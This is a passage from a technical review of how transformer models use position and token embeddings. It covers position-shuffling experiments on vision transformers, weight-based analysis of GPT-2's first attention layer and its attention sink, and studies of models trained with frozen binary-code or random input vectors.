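| DINOv2 | learned vectors | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| SigLIP2 | learned vectors | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| DINOv3 | rotary | 0.66 | 0.96 |

Aligning positions helped most models a lot, so a patch's final vector depends considerably on where the patch was. DINOv2 improved only slightly, though, and SigLIP2 got worse. Each crop also contains a strip that the other lacks, and attention can bring information from that strip into the shared patches. Differences between the crops therefore need not all come from position, although Shi and colleagues argue that they must because the shared pixels are identical.

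The second test used 370 pairs of pictures, each pair showing one scene from two slightly different viewpoints. Shi and colleagues matched points between the two views by the similarity of their vectors and measured the average error in pixels. They repeated the test without position information, with a different random shuffle of positions in each view, and with the same shuffle in both.

| Model | Normal | No position | Different shuffles | Same shuffle |
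|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (learned vectors) | 12.6 | 38.1 | 65.3 | 9.9 |
| CLIP (learned vectors) | 21.4 | 53.8 | 66.8 | 19.2 |
| DINOv3 (rotary) | 11.7 | 51.9 | 60.5 | 60.4 |

All seven models in this test that add a position vector to each patch at the input had a smaller error when both views used the same shuffle than when they used the correct layout. Shi and colleagues conclude that consistent positions matter more than correct ones for these models. But in most of the picture pairs, a point moves by less than the width of one patch between the views, so matching each patch with the one at the same place is nearly always right. A shared shuffle still gives each place its own label, and the models may have matched these labels instead of the contents of the picture. Rotary models have no such label at the input, which may be why the shared shuffle didn't help DINOv3.

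Shi and colleagues altered positions only in trained models, so their results don't show what a model would learn if it were trained with different positions. They did examine VGGT, a model built on DINOv2 and trained to combine several views of a scene. When VGGT processed two shifted crops together, the two vectors for each shared patch first became less similar, then almost identical by the last layer. A probe could still recover each patch's position almost perfectly from the later layers, so VGGT had learned to match the views without discarding position.

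## How the first layer reads token and position vectors

Changing the positions in a trained vision transformer shows that the model depends on them, but not how a layer extracts position from its input. For GPT-2's first attention layer, we can work this out from the weights because no other layer runs before it. The layer has twelve parallel heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. These matrices determine whether the head treats "aunt" and "niece" as similar, or position 499 as close to position 500.

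### Splitting an attention score

Leave out normalisation for now. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at place $i$ and $p_i$ the position vector for that place. A head at place $n$ computes a query from $e_n + p_n$ and compares it with a key from $e_i + p_i$ for every place $i$ up to $n$. With $A = W_Q W_K^\top$, the score is

$$s_i = \tfrac18\,(e_n + p_n)\,A\,(e_i + p_i)^\top = \tfrac18\left(e_n A e_i^\top + p_n A p_i^\top + p_n A e_i^\top + e_n A p_i^\top\right).$$

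The 8 is the square root of 64, the number of coordinates in each query and key. The first term compares two tokens, the second compares two positions, and the last two compare a token with a position. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) notes that this split is exact in attention-only models without LayerNorm.

GPT-2 also adds a learned bias $b$ to every query, which gives two more terms, $bW_K^\top e_i^\top$ and $bW_K^\top p_i^\top$ (also divided by 8). These raise or lower a key's score whatever the current token is. A bias on the keys has no effect, because it adds the same number to every score and the softmax cancels it.

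Now fix the current token and its place. Let $P_i$ be the sum of all terms that contain $p_i$, and $E_i$ the sum of those that contain $e_i$. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns the sum into a product:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{P_i}\,e^{E_i}}{\sum_j e^{P_j}\,e^{E_j}} = \frac{k_i\,e^{E_i}}{\sum_j k_j\,e^{E_j}}, \qquad k_i = \frac{e^{P_i}}{\sum_j e^{P_j}}.$$

The numbers $k_i$ form the head's positional kernel. If every token in the text were the same, all the $E_i$ would be equal and cancel, leaving $\alpha_i = k_i$. The kernel is therefore the attention pattern the head would have if attention depended only on position.

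Suppose the last three tokens are " early", " sap" and "iens", where "iens" is the current token, and the kernel gives their positions 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the factor $e^{E_i}$ is 8 for " sap" and 1 for the others, the products are 0.1, 2.4 and 0.6. Dividing by their sum gives attention of 3%, 77% and 19%. The token factor gives " sap" the most attention even though the kernel is largest at the current position. If the kernel value for " sap" were 0.001, its product would be only 0.008, and it would get very little attention.

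### What normalisation changes

LayerNorm divides $e_i + p_i$ by its standard deviation, so all the terms for one key share a divisor that depends on both token and position. The terms still add up to the score, but $P_i$ now depends on the token as well as the position. Most position vectors in GPT-2 small have a length of about 3.35, so the same position contributes about a third more when the token embedding has length 3 than when it has length 5.

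Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, restores the split by approximating each key as

$$\text{key}_i \approx \sqrt{768}\left(\frac{(e_i + p_n)W_K}{\lVert e_i + p_n\rVert} + \frac{(p_i - p_n)W_K}{\sqrt{\lVert p_i\rVert^2 + C^2}}\right),$$

where $C$ is the midpoint of the range of token lengths. The first part treats the token as if it stood at the current place $n$. The second corrects for its real place, using a typical token length in place of the actual one. The steady lengths of GPT-2's position vectors help here, because swapping $p_i$ for $p_n$ then barely changes the divisor. In six of the twelve heads, tested on 100 texts, the approximation typically moved 5% of the attention to the wrong places. Gibson doesn't report the error for the other six.

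The split can be much cleaner. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) found that, despite LayerNorm, a token part plus a position part accounted for all but 0.002% of the variance in what a small transformer's first attention layer writes to the residual stream. That model learned from walks on a grid, which probably need only a few tokens, so the token embeddings could easily have similar lengths.

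### The slope matters more than the turns

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, kept LayerNorm and studied all six terms in GPT-2 small's first layer without running the model on any text. They found that the term combining the query bias with $p_i$ rises almost linearly with $i$ in most heads. The term that compares two position vectors rises and falls like a sine wave, but it also tends to be high near the current position.

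A linear rise is a preference for recent tokens. If the slope is $c$, then

$$c\,i = c\,n - c\,(n - i),$$

and the softmax cancels $cn$ because it is the same for every key. What remains is a penalty proportional to distance, so GPT-2 has learned the rule that ALiBi's designers built in.

After the softmax, Kamoda and colleagues found almost no trace of the wave. In head 0 at place 500, for example, the wave gives keys around place 150 scores about 3 points higher than the most recent keys (before the division by 8), but the linear term gives the recent keys scores more than 20 points higher. The table's shape can therefore be misleading. The turns of GPT-2's helix stand out most in a plot, but the first layer's attention depends more on a steady trend along the table, which a fixed query bias is enough to measure.

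Slopes of different steepness would also explain the three kinds of positional kernel that Gibson found in this layer. If the slope is $c$ after the division by 8, the kernel is proportional to $e^{-c(n-i)}$. It falls to 37% of its peak over five positions if $c = 0.2$ and over fifty if $c = 0.02$, and it is flat if $c = 0$. Heads 3, 4 and 7 have local kernels that cover roughly the last five tokens, heads 5 and 11 attend almost uniformly to the whole text, and the other seven have kernels that decay slowly, over about 50 tokens. All the kernels keep nearly the same shape when the current token changes, and most also keep it when the current position changes.

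### Joining the pieces of a word

The token-to-token term, $e_n A e_i^\top$, scores every vocabulary entry as a possible partner for the current token. Kamoda and colleagues found that when the current token is "iens", " sap" scores highest among all 50,257 entries in heads 4 and 7. "Al", which makes "Aliens", comes second in head 7. For "tarian", the top entry in head 4 is "Liber", and for " Jackson", the top three in head 7 are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

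To test this beyond hand-picked examples, they checked for each token whether a head's scores were higher for the tokens that often come just before it in ordinary web text. The measure is 1 if the scores perfectly separate those predecessors from other tokens and 0.5 at chance. The table shows the averages alongside the heads' positional kernels.

| Kernel | Heads | Score for finding common predecessors |
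|---|---|---|
| Local | 3, 4, 7 | 0.63, 0.69, 0.88 |
| Slow decay | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.73, 0.40, 0.55, 0.79, 0.44, 0.40, 0.62 |
| Nearly uniform | 5, 11 | 0.29, 0.81 |

A head that joins word pieces needs to favour both the right partner and nearby positions. Only head 7 is clearly strong on both. Head 11 gives likely partners high scores, but it scores a " sap" from 300 tokens ago nearly as high as one immediately before the current token. Heads 1 and 5 score below chance because they favour copies of the current token, and tokens rarely appear twice in a row.

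The measure counts any common pair, including pairs of whole words such as "of the", so it is only partial evidence about word pieces. Single-token words don't need joining, and Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model switches the process off for them.

The term that combines the query bias with $e_i$ also matters. In head 7, it has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rare tokens attract more attention whatever the current token is. Embedding length also tracks frequency in GPT-2, but LayerNorm removes most differences in length before the head computes its keys, so the head must get frequency information mainly from the embedding's direction.

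Predictions from position alone can still fail on real text. At position 500, head 7's average attention to recent positions was close to what its position terms predict, but head 1's was not. Head 1's token-to-token scores range from −47 to 127, which outweighs the effect of position.

### A token's contribution to a summary

The slowly decaying heads are useful for a different task, because their attention covers enough tokens for chance differences to average out. The denominator of the attention formula is an average of the token factors, weighted by the kernel. If the tokens were independent draws, its variance would be

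$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_j k_j e^{E_j}\Big) = \operatorname{Var}(e^{E})\sum_j k_j^2.$$

For a kernel spread evenly over 50 places, the last sum is 1/50, so the denominator varies only 14% as much as a single token's factor. For a kernel spread over five places, it varies 45% as much.

Gibson therefore treated the denominators of six such heads as constants, estimated from one sample text with " the" as the current token. Each earlier token then makes a separate contribution to the heads' output. Multiplying these contributions by the input weights of a neuron in the first MLP layer shows how much each vocabulary entry raises or lowers the neuron's input. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "Colour", "favour" and "London" push its input in one direction, and "color", "mom" and "Texas" push it in the other.

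This precisely describes one thing the embedding of "colour" does, and anyone can check it against the neuron's activations. But deriving it requires the value and output matrices of six heads, one neuron's weights and a sample text. The constants are also only roughly constant, and in heads 6 and 8 they shift for computer code, which has an unusual share of common function words.

### Previous-token heads don't look up a place

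Many heads in GPT-2 small attend mainly to the token just before the current one. Given the helix, a head could do this by rotating the current position vector back by one place and attending to whichever key matches.

Averaging the rows of the position table in groups tests whether heads depend on the exact position vectors. With groups of ten, neighbouring places share one vector, so no head can pick out the previous place by looking up its row. GPT-2's output hardly changes. On a prompt that calls for repeating a word, it still gives the right word a probability of over 99%, and performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100. The main previous-token heads, in the third, fourth and fifth blocks, attend as they did before. In the first layer, the averaging clearly changes heads 4 and 7, which join word pieces, so these heads do seem to depend on the exact vectors.

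The deeper heads must have another source of information about order, most likely the causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. In a second test, every fifth position could not attend to the one before it in the first four blocks, while the position table stayed intact. This disrupted head 11 of the fifth block, the model's most exact previous-token head.

To isolate position inside the model, one can run it on a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtract the average vector from the residual stream. By the third block, the resulting position vectors also form a helix. It lies in nearly the same three dimensions as the original, at angles of 8 to 10 degrees, but it is a different helix. Averaging these vectors in groups of ten just before the third block badly damages that block's previous-token head, although the same averaging in the position embedding table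 had not affected it.

The attention scores of the early previous-token heads suggest how they work:

1. The score rises with place, so later tokens get more attention.
2. The mask removes everything after the current token.
3. The head gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, which removes the current token itself.
4. The latest token left is the previous one.

This also explains a typical error. When a word occurs twice in a row, the previous token matches the current one, so the head avoids both.

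A rising score is also more robust to noise than a peak, which is nearly flat on a slow helix. With an angle of $\omega = 2\pi/512$ per place, a query along the tangent of the helix separates the scores of neighbouring places by $\sin\omega = 0.0123$. A query pointing straight at the previous place would score it only $1 - \cos\omega$ higher than its neighbours, a difference 163 times smaller. Token embeddings add some noise along the position directions, which would easily hide the smaller difference.

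Head 11 of the fifth block works differently. Its score peaks sharply at the previous token, and averaging the processed position vectors just before that block has little effect on the head. It probably combines what the earlier, less exact heads have written to the stream. These mechanisms are less certain than the result of the averaging test because the evidence for them is attention patterns on a few prompts.

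### The attention sink

In many transformers, tokens throughout a text give a large share of their attention to the first position, whichever token is there. This is called an attention sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured it in GPT-2 small on 300 excerpts of prose, maths problems and code, each 40 tokens long. In the fourth to eleventh blocks, tokens in the second half of an excerpt gave the first position 56.3% of their attention on average.

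One hint comes from the table of position vectors, whose first row has an unusually high variance. Kamoda and colleagues showed how this could matter in the first layer. The first position's score there is negative before normalisation, and because of the high variance, normalisation divides it by a large number. This brings the score closer to zero, so the first position gains relative to the others. In long texts, however, the slope towards recent tokens outweighs this gain.

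In the deeper blocks, Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the sink to three parts of the model. The first MLP layer turns the first position vector $p$ into

$$p + \text{MLP}(p),$$

which they call the effective positional encoding. It has extreme values at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. The key matrices of later heads give those coordinates large weights, and the resulting key lines up with the query bias. Because the bias is part of every query, every token then gives the first position a high score. The query bias thus draws attention to recent tokens in the first layer and to the first position further up.

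They tested each part by changing it.

| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% |
| Remove the query biases | 25.1% |
| Skip all MLP layers | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 36.7% |
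| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |
| After the first MLP, swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| After the first MLP, swap the raw position vectors of positions 1 and 2 | 55.7% |

The sink starts from the first position vector, since replacing that vector nearly eliminates it. But both swaps in the last two rows happen after the first MLP has received the ordinary position vectors. At that point, swapping the processed directions affects the sink, while swapping the raw ones does not. Later blocks depend on how the first MLP transforms the first position vector, which can't be determined by inspecting the position embedding table.

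The first MLP is also an unlikely place to look, because its input weights are mostly insensitive to the directions in which position vectors vary. This is expected of a layer that treats a token the same way at every position. The first position is an exception. Coordinate 138, which looked like a possible frequency feature in the token embeddings, has a second use here that is unrelated to token frequency.

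The mechanism is specific to GPT-2 and similar models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also occur in transformers without query biases, without MLP layers or without position vectors. Even in GPT-2, removing the query biases leaves nearly half of the sink, so other causes contribute.

### The effective embedding of a token

The first MLP may transform token embeddings just as thoroughly. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, defines a token's effective embedding as the residual stream vector after the first MLP when the first attention layer is switched off. This vector depends only on the token, like a row of the embedding matrix, so one could compute a table of effective embeddings for all 50,257 tokens from the weights.

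One reason to prefer it is that, in the study, subtracting the original token embedding from the stream just after the first MLP slightly lowers the model's average loss on 3,000 documents, from 3.047 to 3.044. So on average, the later blocks don't need the original embedding once the first MLP has processed it.

Removing the token's raw embedding from the stream probably helps because the input and output embeddings are tied, so a raw embedding left there pushes the model to predict the token it has just received. A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Zeroing the token embeddings in the 30 or so coordinates that matter most for position also lowers GPT-2's loss slightly, provided the output matrix keeps its values there. Training couldn't make that change because, with tied embeddings, it would have changed the output matrix too.

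Which vector to interpret therefore depends on which part of the model one wants to explain. The first attention layer receives the raw row (plus position, after normalisation), so its preference for " sap" before "iens" depends on raw rows. For later blocks, the effective embedding seems the better choice. Similarly, the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers fitted much better after the first block than in the embedding table.

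The raw row still matters despite the loss figures, because the first MLP computes its output from it. Later heads also receive information that the effective embedding leaves out. *Copy Suppression* examines a head in the eleventh block that attends to earlier tokens and lowers the chance of repeating them. The researchers took cases where the head was most useful and, for the most attended tokens, kept only the part of its input that lay along their effective embeddings. Attention to those tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. They then replaced the effective embedding with the vector that reaches the head when every token can attend only to itself and the start of the text. This vector includes the computation of ten blocks instead of one, but the median drop was still 0.06.

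## Models that learn with fixed or random input vectors

GPT-2's later blocks do slightly better, on average, without a token's raw embedding once the first MLP layer has processed it. A model might therefore not need learned token embeddings at all. A few researchers have tested this by choosing the input vectors before training and never updating them. Their results suggest an argument about where meaning is located:

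1. A model can learn well when its input vectors have no semantic structure.
2. What a model can do without is not where its meaning must lie.
3. So semantic structure in input embeddings is optional.

Semantic structure here means that tokens with related meanings or uses have similar vectors or differ along shared directions. The conclusion is about what a designer could leave out. It doesn't imply that the structure in an ordinary learned table is unused or empty, though people sometimes infer this from the same experiments. The first premise is an empirical claim, and its truth depends on what standard we set for "well".

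### Pictures of characters and random noise

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, built each token's vector from the way the token looks in print. He drew its characters side by side in a standard font, squeezed the picture into 32 by 32 pixels, and converted the pixels into 1,024 numbers with principal component analysis. Because there are as many components as pixels, this step only shifts and rotates the vectors. He then scaled every vector to length 1 and kept the vectors frozen while the rest of the model trained on about 9 billion tokens. For a model with 500 million parameters, the training loss followed nearly the same curve as with learned vectors.

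The frozen model also scored 22.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, while its counterpart with learned embeddings scored 11.4%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Bochkov suggests that learned embeddings do worse because they have to encode both a token's form and its meaning. But a score of 11% probably reflects a problem with how the model's answers were elicited or scored, so this comparison is not evidence about reasoning.

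The pictures also have some useful structure. Their vectors cluster mainly by token length, because a long token squeezed into the square makes a denser picture. Tokens with similar spellings may also get similar pictures, and English spelling is related to how words are used.

Random pixels are a stricter test of the first premise. When Bochkov replaced the pictures with black-and-white noise, a 200-million-parameter model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. The model could tell every token apart, so the slowdown suggests that layers learn faster when the input vectors have some structure, even structure that has little to do with meaning. This evidence comes from the learning curves of small models.

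### Replacing the table with 16 bits

In later work Bochkov removed the pictures too and gave the model only the token's number, written in binary. Bit $j$ of token $t$ is

$$c(t)_j = \lfloor t/2^j \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad j = 0, \dots, 15.$$

Each token is represented by its ID in binary, and 16 bits are enough for 65,536 tokens. Token 4 has a single 1, in the third place, and token 5 has 1s in the first and third places. The model receives the 16 bits repeated to fill the width of the residual stream. The unembedding matrix is separate and trained as usual.

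In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) first tried this with models of about half a billion parameters, training three per design from different random seeds. The average perplexity on held-out text was 2.44 with a learned table and 2.36 with binary codes. A third design, which scrambled the codes, reached 2.39 after slightly less training. Perplexity varied by nearly 5% between seeds of the same design, more than the 3% gap between the first two averages. Bochkov doesn't claim that either design is better. The models were weak, and training lasted only about 5,000 updates.

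Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, then trained five larger models, with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, on 100 billion prediction targets each. One had a learned table and the other four had fixed codes:

- plain binary codes
- scrambled codes, in which each new bit records whether the number of 1s among certain old bits is odd or even
- plain codes with a 25th block added to the usual 24, which restores about two-thirds of the parameters saved by removing the table
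- plain codes rescaled so that every token except number 0 has the same length

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and the other tests are multiple-choice.

| Test | Guessing | Learned table | Plain | Scrambled | Extra block | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 25 | 57.79 | 52.40 | 51.44 | 52.85 | 53.34 |
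| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 66.04 | 61.53 | 60.73 | 63.47 | 64.39 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 25 | 37.63 | 34.04 | 34.22 | 35.49 | 36.09 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 72.69 | 70.51 | 71.16 | 70.46 | 71.49 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 50 | 58.56 | 55.33 | 55.01 | 54.70 | 57.46 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 25 | 37.80 | 38.00 | 36.80 | 36.00 | 35.00 |
| LAMBADA | – | 47.72 | 42.75 | 42.29 | 42.85 | 44.52 |
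| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 19.82 | 20.56 | 19.74 | 18.43 | 21.13 |
| MMLU | 25 | 25.32 | 25.88 | 26.11 | 25.13 | 24.74 |

The models with fixed codes clearly learned a lot of English, and they scored about twice as high on HellaSwag as guessing would. But the model with a learned table did better. Halfway through training, it had already scored 54.24%, more than any of the other four reached by the end. Its lead over the best of them was 4.3 points halfway through and 4.5 at the end, so longer training didn't close the gap. All five models scored close to guessing on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, so those two benchmarks don't help compare the designs.

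The smaller study found no such gap, possibly because its training was short. An ordinary table learns each rare token's row from that token's few occurrences, whereas a model with codes reuses the same 16 coordinates for every token. This reuse could help early in training and hurt later. However, the two studies also differ in model size, tokenizer and training text.

Bochkov trained each of the five larger models only once, so differences of a point among the coded models may be chance. Sampling error from the test questions alone is about half a point on HellaSwag and two points on OpenBookQA. The learned table's lead on HellaSwag and LAMBADA is too large for sampling error to explain, but measuring it precisely would require repeated runs.

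Byte-pair encoding usually gives low numbers to frequent tokens, so the highest bits of a plain code carry some information about frequency. Scrambling the codes hides this information, because each new bit depends on at least four old ones. The model with scrambled codes scored only about a point lower on HellaSwag and half a point lower on LAMBADA than the one with plain codes, so the information about frequency probably didn't help much.

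The norm of the codes made more difference. A plain code with eight 1s has norm 32 after repetition, while a learned row starts at about 0.9. The layers' outputs are added to this vector in the residual stream, so they change a larger vector proportionally less. Rescaling the codes to the learned row's starting norm raised the LAMBADA score by 1.8 points, both halfway through training and at the end. So part of the learned table's advantage over plain codes probably comes from the scale of its vectors.

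### Where a coded model has to build its features

A learned table lets training move "aunt" without moving "teapot". With fixed codes, the layers have to build every feature that is specific to a token, and the first attention layer can do very little of this. Write the repetition as a matrix $R$ with 16 rows, so the input is $x(t) = c(t)R$. Any matrix $W$ that reads it computes

$$x(t)\,W = c(t)\,RW = c(t)\,B,$$

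where $B = RW$ also has only 16 rows. The query for a token is the sum of the rows of $B$ where its code has a 1, apart from the rescaling by normalisation. If training adjusts one of those rows to improve the query for "aunt", it also changes the query of every other token with a 1 in that place, which is a large part of the vocabulary.

The same restriction applies to pairs of tokens, such as the " sap" and "iens" that a head in GPT-2's first layer joins. In a coded model, the score for two tokens a given distance apart is

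$$x_n A x_i^\top = c_n\,(RAR^\top)\,c_i^\top,$$

again apart from normalisation. The matrix in brackets is 16 by 16, so a head has 256 numbers with which to score 2.4 billion possible pairs. It could hardly pick out the right partner for each word piece, so a coded model probably has to join word pieces in a later block.

The bits also limit which groups of tokens a weighted sum can pick out. The codes of tokens 0 and 3 add up to the same vector as the codes of tokens 1 and 2, so if tokens 1 and 2 were "aunt" and "niece", no weighted sum could score both of them above zero and both tokens 0 and 3 below zero.

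An MLP layer can get around this because it is non-linear. In a simplified version, a neuron has weight +1 wherever the code of "aunt" has a 1 and −1 wherever it has a 0. If the code contains eight 1s, the neuron's sum is 8 for "aunt" and at most 7 for any other token. After subtracting 7.5 and setting negative results to zero, the neuron is active only for "aunt". The layer's second matrix can then add any vector to the stream, such as one along a kinship direction.

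A real layer can't reserve a neuron for each token. Bochkov's larger models have 49,152 tokens but only 8,192 neurons per MLP layer, so neurons have to respond to many tokens and combine their outputs. The removed table had 100.7 million numbers, while one MLP layer has 50.3 million, some of which are needed for other computations. The first MLP layer is therefore the earliest place to expect something like an embedding table, much as GPT-2's effective embeddings form after its first MLP layer. Bochkov's experiments don't measure where in the layers this happens.

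### Training only the tables

The reverse experiment leaves the layers at their random starting weights. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the token embeddings, position vectors and unembedding matrix of small transformers. If such a model solves a task, the random layers already computed something useful for it, and training only had to find suitable input vectors and a way to read the output.

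They used four algorithmic tasks. In the first, the model adds two numbers modulo 199. In the second, it reads up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and gives the value that followed a specified marker. In the third, it adds two 10-digit numbers, written with the digits in reverse order. In the fourth, it decides whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs with two-layer models.

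| Task | Only tables trained, width 1,024 | Only tables trained, width 16 | All weights trained, width 16 | Only unembedding trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| 10-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

With a wide stream, the random layers were good enough for all four tasks. A fully trained LSTM of the same width reached only 53% accuracy on 10-digit addition. Training the position vectors also mattered, since accuracy on 10-digit addition with the random layers fell to 48.5% when these vectors stayed at their random starting values.

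Zhong and Andreas propose that training places the embeddings in a few directions along which the random layers happen to compute what the task needs. A wide model has far more directions to choose from, which would help explain why the models succeeded at width 1,024 but failed at width 16. In the modular addition models, ten principal components accounted for 73% of the variance among the embeddings, compared with 42% when all weights were trained. The embeddings also formed circles, like those of the fully trained model that adds modulo 113, even though only that model's layers had learned to add angles.

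Models with random layers are much worse than fully trained ones at storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer models of width 128 to memorize a random answer for each of the 262,144 pairs of numbers from 1 to 512. The fully trained model got 80.5% of the answers right, and the model with random layers got 4.5%. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the model with random layers had fewer trainable parameters and would have needed to store nine bits in each to get every answer right. But it also stored less per trainable parameter, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 for the fully trained model.

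Models with random layers also did poorly on language. On a collection of simple children's stories, the loss was 2.64 for models with random layers of width 512 and 1.35 for fully trained models. A fully trained model of width 32, with less than a tenth of the trainable parameters, did about as well as the model with random layers. The latter's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic but made little sense, and adding more random layers didn't help. Models with random layers also had to imitate a small transformer with random weights. Their error rose sharply as that transformer's width grew from 12 to 16 and then to 32, which fits the idea that random layers can only supply computations that need few dimensions.

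Bochkov's experiments and this one show that the input vectors and the layers can each learn to do much of what the other does, but at least one of them has to be trained. When both are random and only the unembedding matrix is trained, as in the last column of the table, the model fails badly at three of the four tasks.

At least for language, fixing the layers harms a model more than fixing the input vectors. Models with fixed input vectors scored a few points lower on most benchmarks, while a model with fixed layers couldn't generate a coherent story. This is probably because the layers have to combine each embedding with the other words in the sentence, and fixed random layers can only combine them in the ways set at initialization.

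### Frozen patch projections

Chen, Xie and He (2021) came to use a fixed input layer while trying to make training more stable. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* examines MoCo v3, which trains a network on unlabelled photographs to give matching vectors to two crops of the same picture and different vectors to crops of different pictures. Accuracy sometimes dipped suddenly during training. Each dip followed a spike in the gradients, and the spikes appeared in the patch projection, the matrix $E$ that turns pixels into patch embeddings, tens of steps before they reached the last layers.

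Freezing $E$ at its random starting values made training smoother. It also made a linear classifier on ViT-Base's final vectors more accurate, by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 points at three increasing learning rates, with accuracy reaching 73.4% at the highest rate. Freezing $E$ raised accuracy with three other training methods too, by 0.8 points for SimCLR, 1.3 for BYOL and 0.6 for SwAV.

Chen and colleagues point out that a random projection should preserve the information in a patch of the standard size. In ViT-Base, for example, the random $E$ almost certainly has an inverse. If training would have produced some other matrix $E^*$, then

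$$E\,(E^{-1}E^*) = E^*,$$

so the matrices of the first layer could absorb the factor in brackets and compute the same queries and keys from the random embeddings. Normalisation makes this inexact, because it divides by the length of the random embedding instead of the learned one.

A random $E$ can't add information, so the gain in accuracy must come from easier training. Chen and colleagues call the method a partial remedy. Training still became unstable at high enough learning rates, and they think the underlying problem affects all layers.

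Freezing $E$ is also a much milder restriction than freezing random token embeddings, which place "aunt" no closer to "niece" than to "teapot". A random $E$ roughly preserves the distances between patches, up to a common scale factor, so two similar patches of sky still get similar embeddings. With 768 coordinates, the error in these distances is typically about 3%. So this experiment shows that the filters don't have to be learned, but the input vectors still have all the structure of the pixels.

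In a very small model, a random projection did not work as well as a learned one. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*, where they used MoCo v3 to train ViT-Tiny, whose stream has a width of 192. They also found that instability was not the main problem at this size. They don't explain why the learned projection did better, but loss of information is a plausible cause. A projection from 768 pixel values to 192 coordinates has to discard three-quarters of the independent pixel patterns. Training can preserve the smooth patterns that account for most of the variation in photographs, whereas a random matrix discards patterns regardless of how much they contribute.

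This can't easily explain a second contrary result. In *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers on three tasks at once: matching large crops to each other, matching small crops to large ones, and matching partly masked pictures to complete ones. Freezing the patch projection lowered performance, so they left it trainable. To limit instability, they clipped large gradients and made Adam's running average of squared gradients respond faster to recent steps. Their models included ViT-Base, where a random projection need not lose any information. Perhaps the three tasks together benefit more from particular filters, but they mention the result only in passing.

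### Why dispensable structure can still be in use

The fixed-input experiments support the first premise if "well" means clearly above chance and not far behind an ordinary model, but not if it means as well as an ordinary model at the largest scale tested. The second premise is hard to deny, because a model that can work without semantic structure in its input vectors doesn't need meaning to be there. So the conclusion holds for models like these, though they lose some accuracy.

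Bochkov went further in 2025, concluding that semantics in language models is not a property of the embedding matrix. This doesn't follow. A model trained with frozen vectors develops layers that make up for them, while the layers of an ordinary model develop together with its table and may rely on whatever structure the table acquires. (His larger study of 2026 makes the narrower claim that learned input rows are useful but not necessary.)

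Chen and colleagues found that training the vision transformer ViT-Base without position vectors lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points. Removing the vectors from a model that was trained with them does far more damage.

Finding out whether a particular model uses the structure in its table requires experiments on that model. Moving the embedding of "winter" along a word-pair axis changed how Gemma answered questions about winter, and a small model learned addition far better with number embeddings taken from a pretrained GPT-2. Both results show that learned tables can contain information that a model's layers can use.

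The learned table's lead in Bochkov's larger study also shows that learning the rows helps, but not that it helps by encoding meaning in them. It could help because a learned row has 2,048 independent numbers instead of 16, or because training can adjust the vector's length. Testing a learned table with only 16 numbers per token would help to separate these explanations, and Bochkov lists this as a control he has not run. If that table closed most of the gap, the benefit would come mainly from letting training change each token's vector. If it did no better than the fixed codes, the extra dimensions would be the more likely cause.
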